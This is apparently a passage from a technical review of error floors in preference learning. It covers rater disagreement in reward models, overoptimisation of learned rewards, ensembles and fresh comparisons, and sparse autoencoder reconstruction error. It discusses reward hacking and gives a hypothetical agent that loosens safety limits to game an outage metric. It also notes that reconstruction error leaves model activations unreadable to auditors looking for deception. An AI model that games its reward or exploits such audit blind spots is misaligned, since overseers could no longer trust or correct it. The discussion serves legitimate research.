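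Reward models show a similar pattern. *DualEval* (2026) tested a proprietary reward model on Arena comparisons with a clear winner. The model predicted the user's choice 87.5% of the time for maths, though on only 120 pairs, and 72% to 74% of the time for other subjects. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared models' ratings with people's on 500 items. The correlation was 0.43 overall for both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and about 0.25 on the 60% of items with the most disagreement.

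### Three kinds of labelling error

Random errors in the training labels do not set a permanent limit on accuracy. They shrink majorities by the same formula that applies to a randomly flipped answer key. With 30% of the labels flipped, a majority of 95% shrinks to 68% and one of 60% to 54%. Both remain majorities, so a model with enough data can still learn which response most people prefer. However, the ideal difference between the two responses' scores also shrinks. It equals ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the majority's share, and falls from 2.9 to 0.75 when a majority of 95% becomes 68%.

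An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) matches this calculation. Wu swapped between 0% and 50% of the preference labels in HH-RLHF, then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on them. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% of labels swapped, and fell to chance only at 50%. But the average score difference between preferred and rejected responses halved much earlier, at about 16% of labels swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss this damage, which matters when the scores are later used to train another model.

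Errors that follow a pattern do more harm than random ones. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, both models lost nearly all of their signal, but swapping the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. Real mistakes are probably more like the first case, since people are more likely to choose the worse response when two responses are close.

Errors in the test labels cap the measured score even if the model has learned perfectly. WorldPM describes an Arena comparison in which a user asked for a proof or disproof of a false claim about divisibility. The user preferred a response that "proved" the claim to one that gave a valid counterexample. The 72-billion-parameter model scored the counterexample higher, which counted as an error on the test. More raters per pair would correct many such labels, as long as the raters make different mistakes.

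Biases that raters share are harder to remove. Suppose most people choose the longer of two equally useful responses. Training on more labels from similar people would make a model rate longer responses as better with more confidence, and a test that used similar raters would give it a higher score for this. The measured error could fall while the model's predictions moved further from what people would choose after careful thought.

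On WorldPM's held-out forum pairs, people somewhat favoured longer answers, and the models initially overpredicted this preference. Early in training, the models were right on 82% of the pairs where people had chosen the longer answer but only 57% of the pairs where people had chosen the shorter one. Accuracy on the shorter-answer pairs then rose with more data. The extra votes made the models overpredict the preference less, but they could not show whether the preference itself was justified.

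### Why the WorldPM models stopped improving

WorldPM's loss rose with more training on some of the subjective tests. Disagreement between raters does not explain this, because it would only make the loss level off. Later reward models have also done far better on the same Arena test, so WorldPM had not reached the limit that disagreement sets on performance there.

Noise in the forum votes is also a weak explanation. The winning answer is more likely to be better than its rival when the vote gap is large, yet models trained only on pairs with a gap of eleven or more votes matched Arena users' choices 62.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for gaps of one or two. Removing pairs that another reward model disagreed with also made little difference.

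A better-fitting explanation is that the people who produced the training data differ from those who produced the test. WorldPM trained separate 7-billion-parameter models on 800,000 pairs from each of three websites. The model trained on Reddit data matched Arena users' choices 55.1% of the time, compared with 60.2% for Quora and 62.8% for StackExchange. The topic seems to matter much less, because training only on StackExchange's mathematics forum gave 62.9%.

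Replacing the forum votes with a similar number of comparisons from an existing preference dataset raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score to 65.5%. The 72-billion-parameter model reached 67.6% with the same data, so a larger model did predict people's choices better when the data was more suitable. Increasing the forum data from 800,000 to 2 million pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by only about 0.3 points.

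In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence that the training data was the problem. They started with 40 million pairs from public preference datasets. Human annotators checked some labels with search engines and other tools, and AI models then labelled more pairs by following similar human-checked examples. Reward models later filtered the rest, leaving 26 million.

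On the Arena test, accuracy rose with model size in both families, from 65.3% at 0.6 billion parameters to 70.6% at 8 billion in one, and from 66.6% at 1 billion to 77.3% at 8 billion in the other. The best version reached 79.8% after the researchers added discarded pairs with their labels reversed. More data helped only when the labels were good enough. In an earlier trial, adding 12 million pairs without this checking gave no improvement over the starting model across six benchmarks.

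A score of 79.8% means that the error floor on this test is no higher than about 20%, if none of the test comparisons were in the training data. It is less clear how far the gain carries over to matters of taste. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) tested several of the same models on other Arena comparisons, leaving out questions that required technical accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter model that had scored 77.3% averaged 68.7%, and the one that had scored 70.6% averaged 66.9%, so the gap between them shrank from 6.7 points to 1.8.

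The seven models that Jia and colleagues compared scored from 59% to 84% on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, but only from 60% to 69% on the subjective comparisons. The best Skywork model shows a similar contrast. It scored 86.5% on RewardBench 2 and 97.8% on the original RewardBench, but its lowest score on the seven benchmarks in that study was on the Arena test.

### Disagreement as information

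Some researchers object to treating disagreement as error. If 60% of people prefer one response, a model should learn the 60–40 split, and training it only on the majority choice discards that information. But even a model that predicts the split correctly can't predict which raters will be in the 40%, so its loss on that pair can't fall any further.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) reports an experiment on 3,113 pairs of sentences for which 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One model learned from the majority answer and another from the full split of answers. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 76.9% and 77.8%. But the second model's uncertainty matched human disagreement more closely, with a correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.49 for the first.

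The number of raters needed depends on the purpose. About 10 raters per item gave most of the improvement in predicting how people's answers would split, but ranking items by how much people disagree took 20 to 50. These numbers may differ for preferences between AI responses. Kohli notes that most language datasets have only three to five raters per item, which is too few to measure the splits well.

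Reward models can use this information. Wang and colleagues built one that predicts a range of possible ratings for each response instead of a single score. Skipping the 30% of comparisons it was least certain about raised its accuracy on one set of helpfulness judgements from 80.8% to 88.1%. On the Arena test, which did not allow skipping, two versions scored 62.5% and 63.0%, compared with 63.1% for the ordinary reward model whose language model they reused.

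Raters can also say how much better one response is than another. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", and let the models learn the boundaries between these levels. The models' predictions were within one level of the rater's answer about 85% of the time. These labels carry more information per comparison, so a model could need fewer comparisons, but they don't identify whose preference the model is predicting.

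#### What more context could resolve

Getting below the disagreement floor requires information about the person who is choosing. Majumdar expresses the limit as a reliability ceiling:

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output Y before seeing the input X, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the input removes. In the worked example, with the responses in random order, H(Y) is 0.69 nats and 0.44 nats remain after seeing the pair. R* is therefore about 0.37, although the best possible accuracy is 77.5%. No model can exceed R*, because it computes its output from the input alone, and computation cannot add information about Y that the input lacks.

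The proof assumes that the model receives only the input, so adding missing facts to the input can raise the limit. The limit is permanent only for matters of taste, and the theorem doesn't show how much disagreement comes from taste. Majumdar's evidence is that top scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum, while the maths benchmarks that have levelled off did so near perfect scores. Inconsistent grading of the writing could produce the same pattern.

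Much disagreement may come from missing context about the user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of good responses in which only one meets a particular user's criteria. Without those criteria, the best model tested was right 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic, and larger models were not consistently better. A model given the criteria matched human ratings on 97.5% of pairs. However, the researchers wrote the rejected responses to violate the criteria, so ordinary preferences would be harder to predict.

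In practice, a developer would have to infer a user's criteria from past behaviour. Ma and colleagues found that adding a user's earlier questions to the input made reward models worse. When they trained a separate model to turn those questions into a list of likely criteria, the reward models recovered and often beat their original scores. Jia and colleagues reached 97.3% with explicit criteria, but GPT-4o had written those criteria after seeing the same two responses. Their result shows that a model can apply a stated preference, which is easier than inferring one from past behaviour.

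Even perfect knowledge of a person's tastes would leave some prediction error if their choices are unstable. The ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. Wu tested stability more directly with 50 people by secretly replacing the response they had chosen with the one they had rejected, then asking them to explain their choice. They did not report the switch in 91% of 200 trials. Some may have noticed and said nothing, but the result suggests that many of the choices reflected weak preferences.

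The WorldPM result is therefore evidence of an apparent error floor as the amount of forum data grows, based on loss curves for three model sizes. Training on better-matched and better-checked comparisons has since lowered the error on one of the same tests, so at least part of that floor came from the training data. Disagreement between people still creates a floor that neither larger models nor more labels of the same kind can remove, though its height is uncertain. For the expert comparisons of research reports, the floor is between 17% and 29% error when predicting the choice of one randomly selected expert. Predicting the majority choice of a larger panel would lower it, as would giving the model reliable information about what a particular user wants.

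## Optimising a model against a learned reward

Developers use reward models mainly to improve other models. This exposes the reward model's errors, because optimising for high scores finds both good responses and bad ones that the reward model overrates. Overoptimisation means raising the learned reward so far that the gold reward, which experimenters treat as the true score, stalls or falls.

### The 2022 overoptimisation curves

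Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels, then optimised a language model against these smaller reward models and scored the results with the large one.

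They optimised with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the language model unchanged. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. KL divergence measures how far either method moves the outputs from those of the original model. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

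If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R followed these formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the original model. The constant α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how soon the reward model's errors cancel the gains. With best-of-n, R peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), and falls back to zero at d = α/β. With reinforcement learning, R peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

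Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000 well. The reinforcement-learning formula can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models reached higher peaks. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not raise the gold reward, but using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. The researchers found no clean formula for the effect of data.

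Random errors alone would not make the gold reward fall. If each score were the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, choosing higher scores would still raise the gold reward on average, though by less than the scores rise. A fall requires another kind of error, such as the reward model overrating responses unlike any in the training data.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied three methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. Quality rose and then fell as KL divergence from the starting model grew, and the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curves well. When the models were allowed to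 diverge the most, quality peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The largest model showed little or no decline under one of the three methods.

The pattern also appears when an AI judge scores responses against a written list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a weaker judge and checked its answers with a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a proof that this rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among finished responses, such as best-of-n.

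### A limit set by the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues supplied the missing formula for data. They treat optimisation as a selection problem, in which a developer has to pick a good response from a huge collection using only a list of past comparisons. Each response has a fixed gold reward, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution, and each prompt makes a random subset of the responses suitable. The developer chooses which pairs to compare before knowing the rewards or the prompt. The gain then satisfies

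Δ ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

- Δ is the gain, meaning the average gold reward of the chosen responses minus the average μ for the original model.
- σ is the standard deviation of gold rewards across responses.
- K is the KL divergence budget, which limits how far the optimised model may move from the original one.
- M is the number of comparisons.
- p is the probability that any given response suits a given prompt. It stands in for how well comparisons made for one prompt carry over to others.

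Each of the two quantities inside the minimum gives a bound with its own proof. The bound from the first, K, reflects how rare excellent responses are, since making rare responses common requires a large KL divergence. The original model chooses without knowing the rewards, so the reward of its choice follows the Gaussian distribution. A standard inequality from information theory then gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This explains why gold reward initially grows with the square root of the KL divergence in the 2022 curves.

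The second quantity comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Even if the developer knew the exact rewards of these 2pM responses, they could do no better than choose the highest, and the highest of N Gaussian draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2·log N) on average. The developer knows nothing about the other responses, so choosing one of them yields μ on average. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for this option.

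In this argument, the developer already has perfect knowledge of every compared response, so cleaner labels cannot raise the limit. Disagreement between raters makes the limit harder to reach, but the limit would exist even if they all agreed.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a developer can get close to the upper limit. The developer takes about √(2M) responses, compares every pair, and ranks the responses by the share of comparisons they win. For large K and M, picking the highest-ranked suitable response gives a gain within a factor of √2 of the limit. The reward model in this proof scores each response at its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so more optimisation never lowers the average gold reward, and the gain levels off. The falls in gold reward in real experiments must therefore come from reward models that use their comparisons less well than this ideal one.

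### How well the law fits

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of gold rewards. A language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users, and the gold model labelled the resulting 300,000 pairs. The researchers trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward that each reward model achieved at any n.

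They also tried "tilting", which gives higher-scoring responses exponentially more weight and approximates ideal reinforcement learning. In some runs they added noise to the labels by choosing the preferred response at random, with odds based on the difference in gold reward. This changed about a third of the labels.

The table shows R², the share of the variation that each formula explained, for four of the ten settings. Every formula had the form a + b·f(M), with a and b free.

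| Reward model, labels and method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely separate √(log M) from log M. The log M curve fitted slightly better in both noisy settings with the smallest reward model, while statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger reward models with exact labels. The two curves are hard to tell apart because, if they start and end at the same points, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

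None of the rival formulas levels off, and a curve that approaches a constant might have fitted just as well. The experiment therefore can't show that gold reward keeps growing with data forever, and that claim depends on the proof.

### A ceiling in optimisation but not in data

Optimisation and data affect the bound very differently. The table shows the bound's values for p = 1, the most favourable case, in which every comparison is useful for every prompt.

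| Comparisons (M) | KL divergence at which the bound stops rising (nats) | Largest possible gain (in units of σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 8.7 | 4.17 |
| 30,000 | 11.0 | 4.69 |
| 300,000 | 13.3 | 5.16 |
| 3,000,000 | 15.6 | 5.59 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 22.5 | 6.71 |

With a fixed set of 300,000 comparisons, the bound stops rising at 13.3 nats, which corresponds to best-of-n with n at about 1.6 million. More optimisation compute beyond that point, such as searching a billion responses, would not raise the largest possible gain.

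In this model, the gain from more data has no such ceiling, but it grows very slowly. Collecting ten times more comparisons, from 300,000 to 3 million, raises the largest possible gain by only about 8%, and doubling that gain would take about 6 × 10²² comparisons. A developer who plotted gold reward against the number of comparisons would see an almost flat line and could easily fit a constant to it, but that constant would be an artifact of the fit.

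The smaller p is, the more new data helps. If one response in a thousand suits a given prompt, going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons raises the limit by 17%. The experiment suggests that p is small. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of about 8 nats, so if p were 1, the optimisation half of the bound would be the smaller half once there were more than roughly 1,500 comparisons. The data half can explain the continued growth up to 300,000 comparisons only if p is at most about 1 in 200. Alternatively, the growth may have come from reward models becoming more accurate with more data, an effect the selection model describes only loosely.

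### Assumptions behind the law

The Gaussian assumption matters most at the top of the range, because optimisation favours the responses there. A Gaussian distribution has no maximum, so it implies that a better response always exists. If answers to a question can only be so good, real gold rewards do have a maximum. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold rewards of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. The upper limit still holds if the top tail is thinner than a Gaussian one, but the true limit would then be lower.

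A 70-billion-parameter reward model is also a convenient but imperfect substitute for people. Unlike people, it gives the same response the same score every time, and it may make some of the same mistakes as the smaller reward models, since all of them are language models trained on similar text. The experiment also only reweighted existing responses, whereas reinforcement learning can lead a model to write responses that the original would almost never have produced. Reward models may make worse mistakes on those responses.

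The proof also assumes that the developer picks the pairs in advance. Within the selection model, choosing each pair based on earlier comparisons would not help much, because M comparisons would still involve at most 2M responses and the reward of one response gives no information about the reward of another. Real responses, however, resemble each other, so a reward model that learns that people dislike invented citations can apply this to millions of responses it has never seen. An improved language model can then generate better responses to compare. This kind of generalisation is the main reason to expect that a better method could beat the bound.

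### Larger reward models

A larger reward model helps, but it does not prevent overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using AI judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to pick the better of two stories. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes supplied the gold judgements. Among judges that gave an immediate verdict, larger ones produced better writers, even when the judge was bigger than the 4-billion-parameter writer.

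The gold rating, measured in Elo points (a scale from chess that turns wins and losses into ratings), could still peak and fall. With a trained 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before each verdict, the writer's rating reached 803 and then dropped to 501 by training step 460. With an untrained judge of the same size, it was 542 at that step.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test also poorly predicted how useful it was for training. Judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold model more often at every size, yet judges that answered immediately produced better writers in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be what made the writers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found weak evidence that reward models with equal test loss are equally robust to optimisation. The later results suggest that this does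 not hold across different kinds of reward model, so lower error on a preference test does not guarantee a higher peak.

### Ensembles

Averaging several reward models should help if they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how far this can go. Suppose J judges have errors with the same variance s², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is

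s²·(1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J)

As the number of judges J grows, this approaches ρs², an error floor that comes entirely from mistakes the judges share. In their tests with real reward models, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. If adding judges left the correlation unchanged, no number of them would be worth more than 1.8 independent ones.

Optimisation makes the remaining error worse. When the best-scoring of N responses is selected, the average score overstates its quality by an amount that can grow with √(log N), so searching over more responses exploits shared mistakes more.

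Checking whether the judges disagree does not reveal these mistakes. If they all overrate a response by the same amount, their scores are the same as if the response were that good. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence of quality, such as an answer key.

On 120 school mathematics problems, five judges together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. The language model that wrote the answers got only 3% of its attempts right, so the benefit may be larger or smaller with better models. No weighting scheme clearly beat a plain average.

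Yang and colleagues tried something similar without extra judges by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the scoring criteria at each training step. This makes it harder for a model to raise its score by satisfying one easy criterion. On science questions, the model's final score from the stronger judge was about 53% instead of 46%. The peak scores hardly changed, so the method mostly limits the damage from training too long.

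### Fresh comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on comparisons of responses that developers collected once from a fixed model, according to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025). As training changes the model, its responses resemble those in the comparisons less. Developers can instead collect new comparisons from the improved model and retrain the reward model on them.

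Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of iterated RLHF, with comparisons on 1,000 prompts per round. After the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar distances. Training reward models on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but models trained only on the newest comparisons also avoided the collapse, so the benefit of fresh data did not come only from having more data.

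The gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Restarting the language model from its original state each round worked better than continuing from the previous round's model, because badly overoptimised models did not recover. The models were small by current standards, with at most 410 million parameters in the language model and 160 million in the reward models.

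*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a method that updates the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter language model after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, and a hundred small networks attached to the reward model predict which response in each pair a rater would choose. The rater then compares the pair on which these predictions vary most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched standard training on 200,000.

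The researchers extrapolate that a million comparisons chosen in this way would match a billion ordinary ones. This is a smaller improvement than it sounds, because the square-root-logarithmic curve is so flat. Going from a million comparisons to a billion raises the bound by only about 21% when p = 1, so a method that improves the gain by that much would appear a thousand times more efficient.

The extrapolation also can't show whether fresh comparisons have an error floor of their own, because its formula assumes that the new model's win rate against the original one approaches 100%. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced human raters in both training and testing, so any of its mistakes that the new model learned would count as improvements.

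### When more optimisation is dangerous

In the selection model, too much optimisation at worst wastes compute, because an unknown response is on average as good as one from the original model. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a similar problem without that assumption. Its AI system acts in the world and is rewarded only for the outcome, and most possible outcomes are far worse than what happens if the system does nothing useful. For example, a utility company's coding agent that acts at random will probably break very little, but a highly capable one that minimises recorded outages might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns.

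They ask how much information a fixed reward function must contain about what its designer wants before a highly capable system can safely maximise it. Their answer, in bits, is at least

(1/q) · D(v, u)

Here q is the best chance a capable system has of bringing about any particular outcome it aims for, averaged over the environments it might face. The lowest acceptable average value is v, and u is roughly the value of maximising a reward function unrelated to the designer's wishes. D is the KL divergence between flips of two coins that land heads with probabilities v and u.

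If v = 0.5, u = 0.01 and q is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. A comparison label carries at most one bit, so the developer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic requirements to be far larger. Describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and the reward function would need to rank millions or billions of safe outcomes in case the first ones are unattainable.

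The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. The same assumption limits the data half of Aouad and colleagues' bound, and it is just as doubtful here. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement stays huge because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But they still treat the groups as unrelated, so a few broad principles that rule out most disasters could not reduce the requirement in their model. They also leave open whether the result applies to AI systems that stop learning before deployment and may not be maximising any reward.

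They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". Under mild conditions, some reward function containing very little information still improves on doing nothing useful, if the optimisation is weak enough. This resembles the rising part of the 2022 curves. Stopping early keeps the system on that part, but gives up what stronger optimisation could have achieved with a better reward. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the reward function as the system acts, which is close to what the experiments with fresh comparisons do. Those experiments have so far used simulated raters and ordinary chat prompts, where mistakes do little harm.

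For a fixed set of comparisons, gold reward has a ceiling however much optimisation compute is used. A proof in an idealised model supports this, as do repeated experiments in which gold reward peaked and then fell. In the same proof, gold reward keeps growing with the number of comparisons, but very slowly, and measurements agree with this up to 300,000 comparisons. The best-supported way to raise the ceiling is to collect fresh comparisons from the model as it improves. Larger reward models also help.

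## The constant term in sparse autoencoder error

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to study the internals of language models, also appear to have an error floor. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found it in 2024 when they trained sparse autoencoders on activations from GPT-4.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model computes an activation x for each token at every layer, and a single number in that list usually has no clear meaning. A common explanation is that models represent more concepts than the list has numbers, so each concept is spread over many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this with a dictionary of n entries, each of them a list as long as x. The version that OpenAI used works in four steps:

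1. The encoder compares x with a learned pattern for each entry and gives every entry a score.
2. It keeps the k highest scores and sets all the others to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each of the k remaining entries by its score and adds them up, which gives the reconstruction x̂.
4. During training, the program adjusts the patterns and the entries to shrink the squared difference between x and x̂.

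In symbols, the first three steps are

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec·z + b

W_enc contains the encoder's patterns, W_dec contains the dictionary entries, z is the list of scores, and b is a learned offset. Older designs penalized using many entries instead of fixing k. This penalty also pushed the remaining scores towards zero and made the reconstruction worse.

With a million entries and k = 32, the autoencoder describes each activation using 32 of those entries and their strengths. Some GPT-4 entries activated for the same concept in several languages, and others for technical concepts such as algebraic rings. In GPT-2 small, a much smaller and older model, the researchers found an entry for profanity, and when they forced its score below zero, the model swore much less.

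This is useful to an auditor who wants to know, for example, whether a model is planning to deceive its user. But the auditor can read only x̂. Anything in the difference between x and x̂ has no label, so even a complete search of the dictionary would miss it. That difference can also affect the model's behaviour. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an attempt to explain a model's behaviour through networks of dictionary entries. Removing the part that the entries left unexplained severely disrupted the model.

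### The 2024 scaling law

The OpenAI team trained autoencoders of many sizes on one layer, five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. For autoencoders trained until they stopped improving, the error relative to guessing the average activation followed

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k·ln k + β_n·ln n + γ·ln k·ln n) + exp(ζ + η·ln k)

The first term is the reducible error. The second term does not contain n, so it is the error floor that remains however wide the dictionary is. For any fixed k, the formula reduces to A·n^(−a) + E, with A = exp(α + β_k·ln k) and a = −β_n − γ·ln k.

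| Constant | Fitted value | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| α | −0.50 | Sets the overall size of the reducible error |
| β_k | 0.26 | Makes A larger as k grows |
| β_n | −0.017 | Gives the part of the exponent a that does not depend on k |
| γ | −0.042 | Makes error fall faster with dictionary width when k is larger |
| ζ | −1.32 | Sets the overall size of the floor |
| η | −0.085 | Lowers the floor slowly as k grows |

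For k = 32, the floor is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln 32), or about 0.20. The exponent a is 0.163 and A is 1.49. Going from a million entries to 16 million lowers the reducible error from about 0.16 to 0.10, and the total error from 0.36 to 0.30. The floor makes up two-thirds of the error that remains.

Halving the reducible error again would take 2^(1/0.163), or about 70, times as many entries, for a total of more than a billion. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to train the autoencoder grew as n^0.65, so training would also take about 16 times as many tokens. If computation per token grows in proportion to the number of entries, training would take over a thousand times as much compute, and the total error would fall only from 0.30 to 0.25.

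The formula gives these values for other sparsity levels:

| k | Floor | Reducible error, 1 million entries | Reducible error, 16 million entries | Increase in entries that halves the reducible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 180 times |
| 32 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 70 times |
| 64 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 37 times |
| 128 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 23 times |

Raising k, the number of entries used at once, mainly lowers the reducible part of the error. Doubling k lowers the floor by only about 6%, and halving the floor would take a k of more than 100,000. The formula would stop applying long before that, because once k approaches the number of values in the activation, the autoencoder can reconstruct the activation trivially by learning a new set of coordinates that is no easier to read than the old one.

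GPT-2 small's activations have 768 values. At k = 256, and especially at k = 512, autoencoders trained on them began to learn many entries that were active on a large share of all tokens. These entries were noticeably harder to interpret, and the scaling trends broke down. Even at lower values of k, raising k made entries harder to explain by the words that activate them.

At k = 32, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more dictionary entries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as entries were added. A developer would therefore have to widen the dictionary for each larger generation of models to keep the unexplained share constant.

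### Whether the constant is a real floor

One argument for a true floor of zero is that a dictionary with an entry for every possible activation could reconstruct each of them perfectly, even with k = 1. The constant therefore surprised Gao and colleagues, who also point out that such a dictionary would be useless, because listing the activations does not explain them.

If activations with 768 values could point in any direction, a sparse autoencoder that used one dictionary entry at a time would need more than 10^115 entries to reduce the error to 0.5, which is more than anyone could build. Real activations have more structure and need far fewer entries, but the example shows how part of the error can shrink to zero in theory and still hardly change at any size developers can build.

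The OpenAI team similarly suggests that activations mix parts with different amounts of structure, and that error falls more slowly for the less structured parts. At the extreme, some of the activation might be pure noise. To see how error falls on noise, they trained autoencoders on random Gaussian data with 768 values per item. The exponent was 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for activations of the same length from GPT-2 small. Halving the error takes about 14 times as many entries at an exponent of 0.26, and about 34 million times as many at 0.04.

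A component with an exponent of 0.04 would shrink by only about 10% between a million and 16 million entries, so a fitted constant could easily approximate it. The experiment shows that noise would produce something very like a floor, but not that GPT-4's activations contain noise. The team says it does not fully understand the constant.

The fit is also limited to one layer of one model, one autoencoder design, and texts of 64 tokens. The team lacked the compute to finish training the dictionary with 16 million entries, so it is not part of the series, and the value of 0.10 above is the formula's prediction for a fully trained dictionary of that size.

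In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested the law more widely, on 844 public autoencoders covering all 68 layers of two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They say the OpenAI team first fitted a formula without a constant, then added one when a wider range of dictionaries showed the error levelling off. Most Gemma layers had dictionaries of only two widths, which is too few to estimate a floor. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, the formula with a floor scored better at five of the six remaining layers than three alternatives, including a sum of two power laws that has no floor.

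This is better evidence than a comparison with a straight line, but it has two weaknesses. First, Zaher and colleagues removed 19 of their 212 data points because they did not fit the expected pattern, such as cases where a wider dictionary had a higher error. Most of these points came from the widest dictionaries. Second, the widest dictionaries received too little training. Those with a million entries were trained on 16 billion tokens, while OpenAI's trend implies that they needed about 60 billion. Undertraining raises the error of the widest dictionaries most, which can make a curve flatten as if it had a floor.

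The choice of formula also changes how much a larger dictionary is predicted to reduce the error. At the three layers of the smaller Gemma model, the exponent was about 0.39 with a floor and between 0.12 and 0.23 without one. Six times as many dictionary entries would halve the reducible part of the error if there is a floor, while halving the whole error if there is none would take between 20 and 320 times as many. Zaher and colleagues link the differences between layers to the geometry of the activations, including its curvature, and leave open whether any error would remain in an infinitely wide dictionary.

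### What lower reconstruction error buys

One way to test whether reconstruction error matters is to replace a model's activations with their reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts text. When the OpenAI team did this at one layer of GPT-4 with the 16-million-entry dictionary, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

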